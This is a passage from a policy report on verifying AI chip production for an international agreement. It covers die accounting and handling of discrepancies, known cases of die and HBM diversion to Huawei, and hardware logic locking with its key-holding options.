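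They should take a larger sample instead. In a sample of 600 rejects, about three from an honest plant would pass on a second try, compared with about 17 from a plant that had hidden another 441 good dies among its rejects. The original test log would also help, since a misaligned needle usually causes a run of similar failures on neighbouring dies or wafers.

### Stock, rework and mixed lots

In the example, all 1,000 wafers are finished before anyone balances the accounts, but a real plant always has unfinished work. If a wafer takes two months to get from the fab gate through final test, a fab shipping 20,000 wafers a month has 40,000 wafers' worth of dies still in progress, including about 1.8 million good ones. Comparing the wafers shipped in a month with the processors finished that month would therefore show a large gap whenever production was rising. Inspectors should follow each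 lot until its last die is shipped or scrapped, and use the monthly balance to check the stocks.

That balance has to include die banks, however long the dies stay there. Under the ChipPAC contract, the packager reported its die bank, work in progress and "stagnant" stock, and sent weekly summaries of the dies it received and the devices it shipped. An inspector could ask for much the same reports. Goods in transit need their own account, which the sender opens and the receiver closes, because otherwise each firm can say that the other has them.

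The books also need a cutoff time. The US nuclear rules require plants to ensure that they inventory every item exactly once and that their records cover all transfers in the period and no others. If the packager counts its stock at noon and a carrier arrives at one o'clock, that carrier belongs to the next period in both firms' books.

Nuclear reporting deadlines are a poor guide for chips. Under a standard safeguards agreement, governments have 30 days from the end of the month in which stock changes to report it, so the IAEA may not learn of a 1 May transfer until 30 June. The US deadlines for firms are much shorter. CustomsMobile's *Inventory change reports*, a copy of the federal rule, gives the sender until the end of the next working day and the receiver ten days. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's official text, *Inventory change reports*, requires the report to identify the batch,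 date, sender and receiver. Ten days is too long for a carrier that a packager will open soon after it arrives. One working day each for the sender and receiver seems reasonable, since both firms already scan the carriers.

Some nuclear fuel plants send their production figures to a secure electronic mailbox, in some cases daily, and inspectors visit at short notice to compare the figures with the material on site. A chip plant should do the same, because a manager who has already sent the day's count cannot change it when inspectors arrive. Inspectors would also need to visit several sites at the same time occasionally, because two die banks in the same city could otherwise move boxes between them and show the same dies to inspectors on different days.

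Rework can move dies from scrap back into shipments. Suppose the test house retests 200 of the 1,069 packages that failed final test, and 150 pass. It ships the 300 dies in those packages, which raises the total shipped to 40,938 and lowers scrap to 22,062. The sum is still 63,000. If the software records the 150 as new packages, the books will contain 300 dies that don't exist, and someone could remove 300 real ones while the total still balanced. The IAEA requires every correction to identify the entry that it changes. A rework entry should also identify the entry it changes, as well as the package.

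Plants also split and combine lots. The ChipPAC contract let the packager split a large lot, but it could mix dies from two lots only if the customer told it to. With two dies in every package, a plant will want to use up leftovers from different lots, and a ban on mixing would waste good dies. When nuclear plants rename or combine batches, they report the decrease in the old batch and the increase in the new one at the same time, so the total stays the same. Chip plants could do the same if they attached the list of die IDs. Without that list, a die missing from a combined lot could have come from any of the original lots.

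Packages with several types of die need a separate balance for each type. At eight HBM stacks per package, the 22,050 packages in the example use 176,400 stacks. Of these, 162,552 leave in finished processors and 13,848 remain in the 1,731 failed packages. Inspectors can check these numbers against the memory makers' invoices. A packager that secretly finished 220 extra packages would have to explain where it got 1,760 stacks. The memory balance won't reveal whether someone has taken unpackaged compute dies to package elsewhere, so the compute dies need their own list.

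### Following up a mismatch

Listing every die creates many small mismatches. The fab in the example ships 1.26 million dies a month. If one entry in 10,000 is wrong, inspectors have 126 discrepancies to clear every month, even when everybody is honest. At two hours each, that is about 250 hours of work, or more than one full-time job. Software can clear many of them, such as a mistyped ID, which produces one missing die and one unknown die with nearly identical IDs.

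Statistical tests raise false alarms too. The IAEA generally keeps the false-alarm rate to around 1 per cent per test, to limit how many cases its staff must investigate. Testing each of the fab's 800 carriers at a 1 per cent rate would mean eight false alarms a month.

A workable procedure would start with the cheapest explanations and become more disruptive only if they fail:

1. Check the records within a day. Look for a typing error, a late receipt, a shipment that turned back, an interposer wafer entered as a compute wafer, or a wafer map read in the wrong direction. The US nuclear rules allow a continuous process to run for up to 24 hours after an alarm while staff look for mistakes of this kind.
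2. Put the affected lot on hold and seal what remains of it at both firms, including the rejects. Nobody can then fill the gap with dies from another lot.
3. Recount at both firms at the same time, without telling either what the other found.
4. Find the last record on which both firms' data agree. Die IDs should narrow the search to one process step, and the machine logs to one shift. NRC (1995), the commission's guidance on these rules, explains that detecting a loss early and knowing where it happened make it easier both to resolve the alarm and to recover the material.
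5. Search the places where dies go astray innocently, such as the sawing film, the machines, the failure-analysis laboratory and the bin of failed packages. Retest a sample of the rejects from that lot.
6. Take a follow-up sample from other lots that went through the same step, and add up the plant's differences over the past six months.
7. If nobody has explained the gap by a fixed deadline, perhaps ten days, report it to all the parties as an unexplained loss. A refusal to let inspectors recount or retest should go to them at once.

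The seventh step has political consequences, and the IAEA uses separate terms to distinguish it from the routine work. A discrepancy is any inconsistency in the records, or between the records and what inspectors see. If nobody can resolve it, inspectors may conclude that material is missing. An anomaly is a condition that might result from diversion. A large gap in the balance may be an anomaly, and so may denying inspectors access.

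Stopping production should be a late step in responding to a discrepancy. Under US federal regulations (eCFR), a plant that may have suddenly lost several kilograms of weapon-usable material must normally suspend the operations concerned while it investigates. The draft treaty *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher et al., 2025) would keep AI chip production halted at an untracked plant until the treaty's technical body declared the monitoring acceptable. That makes sense if a plant refuses to keep records, but it would be far too severe a response to a mistyped ID.

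At a price of $30,000 per processor, holding one carrier's worth of chips delays about $15 million of goods. Stopping all packaging for a fab of this size for one day delays about $400 million. Companies would fight a system that did this several times a month, and inspectors would come under pressure to ignore small gaps. A firm that wanted to hide thefts could also keep careless records on purpose, so that missing dies were hard to pick out among many honest mistakes. The agreement should therefore limit how many discrepancies a plant may have open at once. A plant that exceeds the limit should receive no more wafers until it has cleared the backlog.

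## How dies and memory have left declared channels in known cases

In the best-documented diversion of AI dies, TSMC made the wafers for a named customer, Sophgo, and recorded them accurately, so an inspector at the fab gate would have found every wafer in the records. The dies still ended up in AI processors from Huawei, a Chinese company that US export rules had barred TSMC from supplying since 2020. Sophgo denies any involvement. A Canadian laboratory exposed the diversion by taking one of the processors apart.

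### The Sophgo orders

Huawei's Ascend line is China's main alternative to NVIDIA's AI processors. TSMC made the original Ascend 910 until the restrictions took effect in 2020. Chinese cloud companies such as Baidu are said to have received a successor, the 910B, from 2022, according to heise online's *Mystery surrounding TSMC chips in Huawei accelerators*. Press reports had said that SMIC, China's largest foundry, made the 910B, according to Tom's Hardware's *Huawei's latest AI processors were allegedly made by TSMC*.

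Then TechInsights, which dismantles chips to analyse them, opened at least one 910B and found a TSMC die inside. *Huawei Technologies' Latest AI Chips Were Produced by TSMC* (Bloomberg Law, 22 October 2024) reported this, citing people familiar with the work. According to heise online, TechInsights matched the compute die to N7HPC, a version of TSMC's 7-nanometre process for high clock speeds.

Tom's Hardware raised an innocent explanation, that Huawei might have been using up dies it had bought before the 2020 restrictions, but doubted that old stock could cover sales of more than half a million processors in 2024 alone. People familiar with the matter then told Reuters that the die matched one TSMC had made for Sophgo, a Chinese chip designer. TSMC stopped supplying Sophgo, and in November 2024 the US Commerce Department ordered TSMC to stop shipping advanced chips with AI uses to China.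 In January 2025 the department put Sophgo on the same restricted trade list as Huawei.

According to Clarke's *TSMC cuts off Bitmain-related AI developer after Huawei find*, Sophgo says it has never done business with Huawei, directly or indirectly, and that it sent TSMC a detailed report to show this. Huawei responded that it had never launched a 910B. TSMC says it has not supplied Huawei since mid-September 2020, which is compatible with the diversion because TSMC's recorded customer was Sophgo.

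In an August 2026 letter, the House Select Committee on China called Sophgo a front company and dated the diversion to 2023 and 2024. The committee said Sophgo ordered the wafers as if they were for its own products. But Sophgo is also an operating company that designs AI chips for tasks such as video analysis. It began in 2020 as a spin-off from Bitmain, a maker of Bitcoin-mining chips, and says it has more than ten research sites in China. A foundry that checked only for missing websites and odd telephone numbers would probably have accepted it as a customer.

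The size of any penalty is still unsettled. The rules allow a fine of up to twice the value of the transactions, according to an April 2025 Reuters report republished in Claims Journal as *TSMC Could Face $1B or More Fine From US Probe, Sources Say* (2025). The department had taken no public action against TSMC by then. Sixteen months later, the House committee still called the $1 billion penalty "potential" in its letter. The final sum could be much lower than the maximum. Seagate, an American maker of hard disk drives, paid $300 million in 2023 over sales of more than $1.1 billion to Huawei, or about 27 per cent of their value.

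### Two million dies or three

*DeepSeek, Huawei, Export Controls, and the Future of the U.S.-China AI Race*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, cites government officials who said that TSMC had made more than two million of these dies and that Huawei had all of them. Lennart Heim, then a researcher at RAND, told Reuters that TSMC had made nearly three million chips matching Sophgo's design and that they had "likely" ended up with Huawei. Reuters gave his figure without the calculation behind it.

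The most specific number comes from the chip research firm SemiAnalysis. In *Huawei AI CloudMatrix 384*, Patel, Nishball and Xie (2025) put the total at 2.9 million dies, enough for 800,000 910Bs, which use one die each, and 1.05 million of the newer 910Cs, which use two. They also wrote that Huawei had bought about $500 million of wafers through Sophgo.

A rough calculation suggests that the estimates may be closer than they look, because two analysts could agree on the number of wafers and still differ by 900,000 dies if they assumed different yields. The die measures 665.61 square millimetres, and about 80 fit on a wafer. If TSMC charged $10,000 a wafer, a price assumed here for illustration, $500 million would buy 50,000 wafers holding four million dies. A yield of 72.5 per cent would then give 2.9 million good dies, and a yield of 50 per cent would give two million. Either yield is conceivable.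 CSIS estimates that roughly 41.5 per cent of NVIDIA's processors were defect-free when they moved to the same generation of TSMC process in 2020, but those dies were larger, and a die with a few defects may still be usable.

The $500 million figure is uncertain. SemiAnalysis's founder said in ChinaTalk's *Dylan Breaks Huawei and Tariffs Right* that he had not been able to validate it personally. Someone may have calculated it from the fine, since the maximum fine is twice the value of the sales and $500 million is exactly half of the $1 billion penalty that Reuters had reported eight days before the SemiAnalysis article. The House committee's letter gives the same figure but cites SemiAnalysis, so it adds no independent support. In her July 2026 letter to BIS, the ranking member of the Senate Banking Committee wrote only of "potentially millions" of chips.

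TSMC could resolve most of this uncertainty using its order book and wafer maps. Until it or the Commerce Department publishes the figures, the evidence supports only an estimate of two to three million.

Even the low estimate of two million dies would yield some 750,000 finished processors, since each 910C uses two dies and industry sources told CSIS that about 75 per cent of 910Cs survived packaging. For comparison, NVIDIA reportedly shipped China one million H20s, the reduced-performance processor it designed for that market, in 2024. In *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* (September 2025), Patel, Kourabi and colleagues wrote that this die bank had supplied Huawei through 2024 and 2025 while SMIC built up its own production. They expected the bank to run out within nine months.

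### After the dies left TSMC

According to CSIS, TSMC shipped the dies to China. The public evidence does not identify who packaged them there. TechInsights found packaging closely modelled on TSMC's CoWoS-S, an older relative of the CoWoS-L used for Blackwell, and suspected it was a Chinese copy. heise online names JCET as an example of a Chinese packaging specialist but offers no evidence that it packaged these dies.

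A laboratory can investigate both who made a die and who packaged it. TechInsights' *Kunpeng 920 Huawei SROCV120 And ROCV135CS Advanced Packaging Quick Look Analysis* describes two versions of a Huawei server processor that contain the same dies. Plants in different countries packaged the two versions using different technologies. A treaty inspector who found a 910B with a TSMC die in a Chinese package would want to know which declared shipment took the die to the packaging plant.

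Matching quantities would not necessarily have exposed the diversion, because the false entry was the customer's name. If the Chinese packager had been a declared site and had honestly reported each carrier it received, its receipts would have agreed with TSMC's dispatch notes, and every die could have been accounted for from wafer to finished chip. Under the last-holder rule in some treaty proposals, Sophgo would have been responsible for the dies, and TSMC could have shown that it had handed over all of them.

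The count would still have been of some use to an agreement that capped total AI chip production, because two to three million dies would have appeared in China's total, whoever owned them, as long as TSMC had classed them as AI dies. It would not have been adequate for an agreement that also limits who may have the chips.

Several people could have noticed earlier, including at TSMC, which had the design. Heim argued that the design was plainly for AI and that TSMC should not have made it for a company headquartered in China, given the risk of diversion to a firm such as Huawei. If TSMC had acted on that reasoning, it would have stopped the order before making the first wafer. The American foundry rule now requires much the same judgment, and since November 2026 a designer with a Chinese parent company has no longer been able to avoid a licence by relying on a packager's assurance, as 이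 reported.

The quantity was another clue. Two million dies would mean about 90,000 a month if the orders ran from January 2023 until October 2024, the longest period that fits the House letter. A company known for video-analysis chips would have needed a great many customers for them. Within a few months of the first deliveries, an inspector could have asked to see Sophgo's finished products or their sales records.

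The packager was even better placed to see that the dies were meant for an Ascend, because it presumably received memory, interposers and assembly drawings for one. Whoever tested the packages also needed an Ascend test program. Inspectors could have found the mismatch in the first batch by comparing the customer named on the wafers with the owner of the test program. That check requires access to a plant in China, which a treaty with China would have to guarantee because no American export rule can.

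### What a teardown can and cannot prove

A laboratory can identify who made a die, even when the label is false, by opening the package, photographing the die, cutting through it and measuring its layers under an electron microscope. This works because each foundry's process has its own wire spacing and transistor arrangement. *Chinese fab SMIC's 7nm metal pitch beats Intel 18A* (James, 2026) gives the example of Huawei's Kirin 9030 phone processor, the first chip examined at a laboratory that SemiAnalysis opened in June 2026. SMIC made the processor, whose finest wires repeat every 32.5 nanometres.

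This method does not depend on anyone's records. Even if the fab, the customer and the packager had all lied about the Sophgo order, the die would still have matched TSMC's process. The method also needs no party's consent, provided someone can get hold of the product.

If Sophgo placed its first order in 2023, the teardown did not become public until 10 to 22 months later. Each month of delay may have given Huawei another 90,000 dies, or more if the orders ran for a shorter period. The delay came from having to obtain a processor that Huawei sold mainly to Chinese companies and did not admit to having launched.

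A teardown is also weak evidence of quantity, because one opened processor proves only that at least one die got through. Patel and colleagues wrote that the US government, TechInsights and others had acquired 910Bs and 910Cs, and that all of them contained TSMC dies. That is better evidence of scale, but they did not say how many processors were acquired. If 30 per cent of a product contained diverted dies, ten random samples would have a 97 per cent chance of including at least one (1 − 0.7¹⁰). If the share were 1 per cent, a laboratory would have to open, and so destroy, 299 processors for a 95 per cent chance.

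Later teardowns left it unclear when the dies had left TSMC. TechInsights (2025) announced in August 2025 that it had completed its first analyses of the 910C. Notebookcheck reported that a teardown of a 910C had found TSMC dies with memory from Samsung and SK hynix, and that TSMC had responded that the die was not a newer one. If so, the die may have come from the old die bank. Teardown measurements alone cannot distinguish a die that left TSMC in early 2024 from one that left a year later. An electronic chip ID might, because TSMC could use the ID to look up when it made the die.

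The source of the dies in Huawei's newer products will be easier to infer. According to Epoch AI, the Ascend 950, Huawei's flagship for 2026, uses two dies of about 400 square millimetres each, while the 910C used two of about 665. The stockpiled 910 dies won't fit a package designed for the smaller ones, so a TSMC compute die in a 950 would point to another order rather than to dies left over from Sophgo.

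Patel and colleagues wrote in September 2025 that they believed Huawei was still getting network switch chips and a server processor made with TSMC's 5-nanometre technology from TSMC through shell companies. Their April article had also mentioned a rumour of continuing wafer supplies, which they said they could not verify. These are one research firm's beliefs, but TSMC's statement that it has not supplied Huawei since 2020 does not rule them out, because a shell company would have ordered in its own name. According to the House committee's letter, TSMC has cut ties with other firms over concerns like those about Sophgo, which suggests that the company thinks the risk was not confined to one customer.

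### Memory inside packages that nobody needed

The reported memory case began with the American controls on HBM, which BIS announced on 2 December 2024. Patel and colleagues wrote in April 2025 that the controls covered memory sold by itself, and that a chip with HBM inside could still go to China if its computing performance was low enough.

Patel and colleagues alleged that companies were using this exception to supply memory for other chips. In their account, CoAsia Electronics, Samsung's sole HBM distributor in Greater China, supplied an older generation called HBM2E to Faraday, a company that designs chips for others. SPIL, a Taiwanese packager, then packaged the memory with a cheap logic die, and Faraday shipped the packages to China, where buyers could remove and reuse the memory. Patel and colleagues called the export "technically allowed", so the companies may not have broken any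 law even if the account is accurate.

SemiAnalysis's evidence is circumstantial. CoAsia's revenue rose sharply at the beginning of 2025, just after the controls took effect. In September, SemiAnalysis wrote that revenue had returned to normal and that it believed its disclosures, first privately in January and later in print, had stopped the trade. The jump in revenue shows that the distributor sold more, but not where the memory went or whether anyone removed it from a package. A stack found in an Ascend, with an ID that led back to one of Faraday's packages, would be much stronger evidence. For now this is an allegation by SemiAnalysis, and its two articles do not quite agree. The September article says the controls covered memory more advanced than HBM2E, which would have left no reason to disguise HBM2E.

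If the account is right, ordinary counting would not have detected the scheme. If 1,000 stacks left Samsung, the distributor passed on 1,000, and the packager shipped 1,000 inside packages, the counts would match at every handoff. Nothing was missing until someone in China opened the packages, after production counts no longer applied. Approval of the packager would not have helped either, because SPIL belongs to the ASE group and ASE is on the American list of approved packagers.

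Final test offered the best chance of detection. Patel and colleagues described the packages as non-functional in their September article. An inspector who asked for the test results, and had the plant repeat a few of the tests, would have discovered in the first shipment that a customer was paying for chips that did not work. If the logic dies did work, the product would still have looked odd, since HBM is expensive and there is little reason to attach it to a processor too weak to use it. An export report that listed each product's memory beside its computing performance would show this mismatch. If a product looked suspicious, inspectors could visit the buyer some months later and ask to see the packages in use.

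Far more memory reached China openly. Patel and colleagues estimated that China had obtained 13 million stacks in total, 11.4 million of them directly from Samsung. Seven million arrived in the month between the announcement of the controls and the compliance deadline. Those would supply 875,000 of the 910C processors, at eight stacks each. CSIS points out that the plan for the controls had leaked to the press as early as August 2024, so buyers had time to stock up. Industry sources told CSIS that Huawei may have bought some of its stockpile through shell companies before the deadline.

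The parties to an agreement on AI chips should count existing dies and HBM stacks, and record their IDs, on or before the day the limits take effect. If they announce limits before taking the first inventory, everyone can stockpile in the meantime. Inspectors who then find Samsung memory in a new processor would be unable to tell whether it came from lawful old stock or a recent diversion. The 910C teardown had the same weakness.

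Memory is worth this effort because China has found it harder to replace than logic dies. In September 2025 Patel and colleagues expected CXMT, the leading Chinese memory maker, to produce about two million HBM stacks in 2026, enough for 250,000 to 300,000 910Cs. But they thought SMIC could make millions of compute dies.

### Rejects that still work

Rejected dies can re-enter the market without a front company. Engineers who study counterfeit chips distinguish rejects sold as good parts from used chips sold as new. Used chips often have scratched contacts or traces of old solder, but a reject may have neither because it was never mounted on a board, and its markings can be genuine. Rejects can also reach the market without fraud, as shown by the failed devices that customers returned to a Teradyne manager's former employer.

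The number of dies available to steal depends on the yield. CSIS reported in 2025 that only about 16 of the 80 dies on one of SMIC's Ascend wafers were fully functional. An unknown share of the other 64 worked with reduced performance. If that share were one in four, the wafer would hold 16 usable rejects, as many as its fully functional dies. CSIS adds that NVIDIA's customers showed interest in such parts, but Huawei's showed little. A designer that openly sells weaker versions of its chips will report them as products, but a plant that reports them as scrap holds working processors that are not included in any total.

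Failed packages may be worth even more than failed dies. At the 75 per cent survival rate that CSIS gave for the 910C, a plant that started a million packages would have 250,000 failures, containing 500,000 compute dies and two million HBM stacks. That is as much HBM as Patel and colleagues expected CXMT to make in all of 2026. Some of it would be unusable, since a bad stack may have caused a package to fail. But if companies in China could recover memory from Faraday's packages, as SemiAnalysis alleges, they could presumably recover some from failed processors too.

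In this case, matching quantities works as long as the count includes scrap. If inspectors witnessed shredding every week, they would notice missing rejects within about a week, and sampling would catch dummy dies added to make up the number. Inspectors can also discover the sale later from a buyer's chip, because its fuses identify a position on a wafer map where the die is recorded as having failed and been sent for shredding.

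US prosecutors have concentrated on a different problem, semiconductor smuggling. By November 2026 they had charged 17 defendants in six smuggling investigations under the current administration, according to the Department of Commerce and Department of Justice (2026). Those totals are little help in estimating how often packagers lose dies, because when a rejected die goes missing, no customer complains and customs has no shipment to stop.

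The table compares the cases against four checks, on the assumption that inspectors can enter the plants concerned. Inspectors did not have that access in any of these cases.

| Case | Receiver approval | Customer identity | Quantity matching | Teardown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TSMC dies ordered by Sophgo | Could stop the first shipment, unless the Chinese packager was on the list | Could stop the order before production, if the foundry also judged the design and the volume | Would match, because the wafers were recorded production for a named customer | Caught it, 10 to 22 months after the first orders |
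| Later TSMC chips for Huawei (alleged) | Same as for Sophgo | Same as for Sophgo | Would probably match | Could catch it once a laboratory obtained the product and dated the die |
| HBM exported in simple packages (alleged) | Would miss it, because an approved group did the packaging | Might catch it months later, through visits to the buyers | Would match up to export; repeating the final test could expose it in the first shipment | Could catch it only if the stack's ID showed its route |
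| HBM bought before the controls applied | No restriction to enforce yet | No restriction to enforce yet | Would work only with an inventory on the first day | Shows the maker but not whether the purchase was lawful |
| Rejected dies sold as good ones | Would miss it, because the dies leave an approved plant | Would miss it, because the official customer is honest | Could catch it within about a week, if inspectors count and sample the scrap | Could catch it if the laboratory read the ID and had the wafer map |

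## Locking dies so that unrecorded ones do not work

Stolen, rejected and diverted dies are valuable because they work for whoever holds them. Since 2001 researchers have looked for ways to count chips that a foundry makes in secret, and since 2007 for ways to make those chips useless. The designer builds a lock into the die, which does not work until an outside party supplies a key. Inspectors could then count keys, and a die missing from the records would matter much less.

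### The foundry that makes too many

*Hardware Metering* (Koushanfar and Qu, 2001) describes the problem from a chip designer's side. A start-up orders 10 million chips from a foundry. The first 2 million sell almost at once, but then sales slow, even though a market survey finds about 12 million similar products in use. The start-up suspects that the foundry made extra chips and sold them itself, but it can't prove that any particular chip is illegal because they are all identical.

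Koushanfar and Qu proposed making a small part of the control circuit programmable and setting it differently in every chip, without changing what the chip does. The designer then buys chips on the market and reads their settings. If the foundry reported 10 million chips and made 2 million more, one chip in six has an unreported setting, and 17 random purchases give a 95 per cent chance of finding one (1 − (5/6)¹⁷). A foundry could instead copy reported settings, which takes more purchases to detect. For a foundry that made two chips with each of 1,000 settings, they calculated that checking 100 chips would reveal a matching pair about 93 per cent of the time.

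The extra chips still work, though, so this helps only if someone can find them.

### A separate key for each chip

*Active Hardware Metering for Intellectual Property Protection and Security* (Alkabani and Koushanfar, 2007) goes further by locking the chips. A chip's control circuit steps through a set of states, each stored as a pattern of 0s and 1s. The designer adds a huge number of useless states. When a new chip powers up, microscopic manufacturing differences, like those behind physical unclonable functions, put it in one of the useless states at random.

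The foundry reads the pattern and sends it to the designer, who alone has the map of the states. The designer works out a series of inputs that leads from that state to the normal starting state and sends it back, and the foundry stores it in the chip. With 100 useful states and 30 storage cells, a chip has less than a one in ten million chance of starting up unlocked (100/2³⁰). The designer can also add "black holes", states with no way out, to block random guessing. In simulations, guessing opened a small 12-cell lock after about 80,000 tries, but with two black holes added, a million tries failed to open it.

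A 15-cell lock added 0.8 per cent to the area and 1.3 per cent to the power of the largest circuit Alkabani and Koushanfar tested, and did not slow it down. The lock roughly doubled the area of some small circuits, but that matters little for an AI die. These figures come from design software. The researchers received a quote of $500,000 to manufacture a chip and did not have one made.

EPIC, which Roy, Koushanfar and Markov published in 2008, puts the lock in the logic that does the computing. The designer inserts extra gates on some wires. An XOR gate passes a signal unchanged if its key bit is 0 and inverts it if the bit is 1, while an XNOR gate does the opposite. A wrong key therefore makes the chip compute wrong answers. All chips of one design share one key, but the designer sends it in encrypted form.

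Under both schemes, the foundry has to unlock a die before it can test it. Rahman, Forte and colleagues (2014), in *CSST*, pointed out that a foundry can then understate its yield and ask for more keys. In the earlier example of 1,000 wafers, the foundry would need keys for all 63,000 dies just to run wafer sort. The 630 good dies it could hide by understating yield by one percentage point would already be unlocked, so counting keys would be no better than counting dies.

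### Secure split test, message by message

*Secure Split-Test for preventing IC piracy by untrusted foundry and assembly* (Contreras, Rahman and Tehranipoor, 2013) closed that gap by having the designer decide which dies pass. The foundry and packager run the tests, but the lock scrambles the results so that only the designer can interpret them. In the original version, the tester had to wait at every die for the designer to send a test key. At a fab shipping 1.26 million dies a month, a two-second wait per die would add 700 hours of tester time a month at wafer sort alone.

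Rahman and colleagues' successor scheme sends the results for many dies together. The table shows the messages about one hypothetical die, 14/5/3 of lot N7K2Q.

| Who sends it | Message | Who learns what |
|---|---|---|
| Foundry to designer | The chip ID, a random number that the die generated and encrypted, and a short code computed from its scrambled test output | The designer decrypts the number, works out what code a good die would give and learns whether this one works. The foundry cannot read the number or the result |
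| Designer to foundry | "Pass" | The foundry learns that the die is good, but not what the correct test output is |
| Foundry to packager | The wafer, with good dies marked | The packager learns which dies to use |
| Designer to packager | A new random number that changes the scrambling | The packager learns nothing about the die, and can no longer pass off the foundry's old result as its own |
| Packager to designer | The chip ID and a new code from the test after packaging | The designer learns whether the die survived packaging |
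| Designer to packager | The chip ID and the key | The packager can unlock this die and no other |

The die's random number includes two secret strings of bits, A and B. On each locked wire, the signal *s* becomes

s ⊕ A ⊕ B ⊕ K,

where K is the stored key and ⊕ means that two equal bits give 0 and two different bits give 1. Suppose that four wires have A = 1011 and B = 0110, and that K starts as 0000. Three of the four signals come out reversed. The designer sends K = A ⊕ B = 1101, which cancels A and B, and all four signals pass correctly. The packager sees K but cannot work out A or B from it.

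With locking, a foundry gains nothing by reporting a good die as a failure, because the designer sends no key for it. Dies from unreported wafers also stay locked unless the foundry asks for keys, and the designer can stop sending keys once it has unlocked as many chips as it ordered.

Some scrap would still need guarding. System-level test runs real software, which a locked processor can't do, so the packager must unlock each package before that test and could then falsely report a few as failures. In the 1,000-wafer example, inspectors would have to watch at most the 2,138 unlocked dies that fail final test, instead of all 22,362 scrapped dies. *COMA* (2019) describes a key that changes and is never stored in the chip, which might allow a package to be unlocked only during a test.

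Rahman and colleagues estimate that their scheme adds between 0.02 and 1.6 per cent to the area of a design with 10 million gates, depending mostly on how thoroughly it scrambles the results. They simulated 40 copies of each of two test circuits. The extra area looks acceptable for an AI processor, but the designer would also have to calculate the expected result for every die twice, and a fault in the designer's computers would delay the packager.

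### How well the locks have held

Logic locking, the kind used in EPIC, has a poor record. Plaza and Markov (2014) showed in *Protecting Integrated Circuits from Piracy with Test-aware Logic Locking* that an attacker could often work out EPIC's key from test results. (Markov had helped design EPIC.) They concluded that nobody should activate chips at the fab, and proposed a lock that lets a foundry test chips without unlocking them.

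Subramanyan, Ray and Malik (2015), in *Evaluating the security of logic encryption algorithms*, tested six published schemes and found all of them vulnerable. They unlocked 418 of 441 circuits (95 per cent). Their method needs the circuit diagram and correct outputs from a working chip. A foundry can extract the diagram from the layout it was given, and it can buy the chip. Before this attack was published, Rahman and colleagues had argued that split test resisted the attacks known in 2014.

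It is still unclear whether newer locks can withstand attack. In *Hardware-Efficient Compound IC Protection with Lightweight Cryptography*, Aksoy, Munir and Akleylek (2026) broke four standard types of lock with 128-bit keys, taking between 19 seconds and about six hours. Their own lock, built around a cipher, withstood every attack they tried for three days. It increased the area of the largest circuit by 1.6 per cent and the smallest by 106 per cent.

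They also examined an older lock based on a cipher. Its key stayed secret, but they cut the lock out of the design and recovered the original circuit within 3 to 11 hours. Aksoy and colleagues consider the lock effective against overproduction but not against piracy. An inspector could not rely on that distinction, because a foundry with the original circuit could make new masks, the stencils used to print a design on a wafer, and produce the chip without a lock.

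Tambe, Lodge and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Structural and SAT Attack Resilience in Cryptographic Dynamic Logic Locking*, found a similar weakness in a lock whose effect changes with every clock cycle. Anyone with the circuit diagram could bypass the original version. The researchers then spread the locking gates through the circuit, so that an attacker who did not know their positions would face more than 10⁴⁵ combinations on the largest test circuit. Anyone who knows the positions, including the designer, can in principle still undo the lock.

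*Revisiting Logic Encryption* (Karn, Mankali and colleagues, 2025) reports that researchers have challenged most locking schemes and that attacks needing no working chip now dominate. The paper proposes encrypting the circuit itself and reports better resistance than earlier locks. But the team tested this approach only against attackers without a working chip, which is too easy a test for a product that thousands of customers own.

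All these experiments used small circuits. The largest one that Aksoy and colleagues locked would cover about 0.14 square millimetres, roughly one six-thousandth of an AI die. Their attacks took longest on that circuit, so a lock on a full processor might take longer to break, but these results don't show how much longer. A lock is also hard to repair after manufacture, so if someone broke it, locked dies of that design in die banks and reject bins could become usable.

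How far inspectors could rely on a lock therefore depends on who wants to break it. Plaza and Markov thought it would be extremely difficult to reverse-engineer a large modern chip without the circuit diagram. A thief with stolen dies, or a packager acting alone, would have to do that or steal the diagram. A foundry already has the layout and can alter the masks, so a lock would at best delay a determined foundry.

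### When the designer works for the state

Researchers designed these schemes for an honest designer, who loses money on every extra chip. A government trying to evade a treaty may control the designer, the foundry and the packager together. It could tell the designer to issue more keys, or it could order a version of the chip without a lock, so it would not have to break the lock. A designer can also misuse its keys without a government's involvement. Sophgo was TSMC's customer, so it would have held the keys to the dies that reportedly ended up with Huawei.

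Some researchers have considered the possibility that the designer is dishonest. Chip companies often license parts of a design from others. *An On-Chip Dynamically Obfuscated Wrapper for Protecting Supply Chain* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2018) combined split test with a second layer of protection for the owner of such a part. Alkabani and Koushanfar had already suggested that each supplier put its own lock in its part and collect royalties for every chip. A treaty body could take the supplier's place by providing a locked circuit that every AI die had to contain and issuing its keys.

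Inspectors would need to study the design for ways around the lock, such as a test mode that switches it off. They would also need to examine the random number generator, because a designer who could predict its output could calculate the keys without asking for them. Both checks would require access to some of the most closely guarded files in the industry.

Next, they would have to make sure that the foundry used the approved design. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) considers the same problem for a security chip that would enforce an agreement's rules in AI hardware. It suggests testing every chip independently and locking manufacturing machines to the approved design, so that a representative of an international body would have to authorise any other design. Inspectors could also test a few AI dies from each shipment before activation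 to confirm that they did not work, and open some to compare them with the approved layout.

Testing declared dies does not detect wafers printed from a second set of masks without the lock. To prevent such wafers from being made, inspectors would have to control the masks inside the fab. This may be easier than following every wafer, since a chip design needs only dozens of masks and the fab in the example ships 20,000 wafers a month. But it requires inspecting the fab, which packagers and test houses cannot do on the inspectors' behalf.

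### Who could hold the keys

Designers would be the easiest choice to hold the keys because the published schemes already give them that role and they have a commercial reason to stop a foundry from overproducing. Leaving the keys with designers is enough to protect against theft, but not against the designer's own government. Giving the keys to that government would be worse for a treaty, since the party under inspection would then decide how many chips worked.

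An international body could refuse to issue keys beyond a country's declared production, but it would become an obvious target for spies. *Implementing Homomorphic Encryption-Based Logic Locking in System-on-Chip Designs* (2026) warns that under traditional locking a stolen key can expose the complete design. If the body's computers failed, chips would pile up at the packagers, at a cost close to the $400 million a day estimated earlier for a halt in packaging.

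The best arrangement is probably two locks on each die, with the designer holding the keys to one and the treaty body the keys to the other. The designer could not secretly activate extra chips, and someone who stole the treaty body's keys could not activate any chips without the designer's keys. Keys should differ from die to die, so that a leaked key works on only one. The treaty body would still have to prevent its own staff from misusing its key-issuing equipment, and let the parties check the number of keys issued against the number of dies that reached final test.

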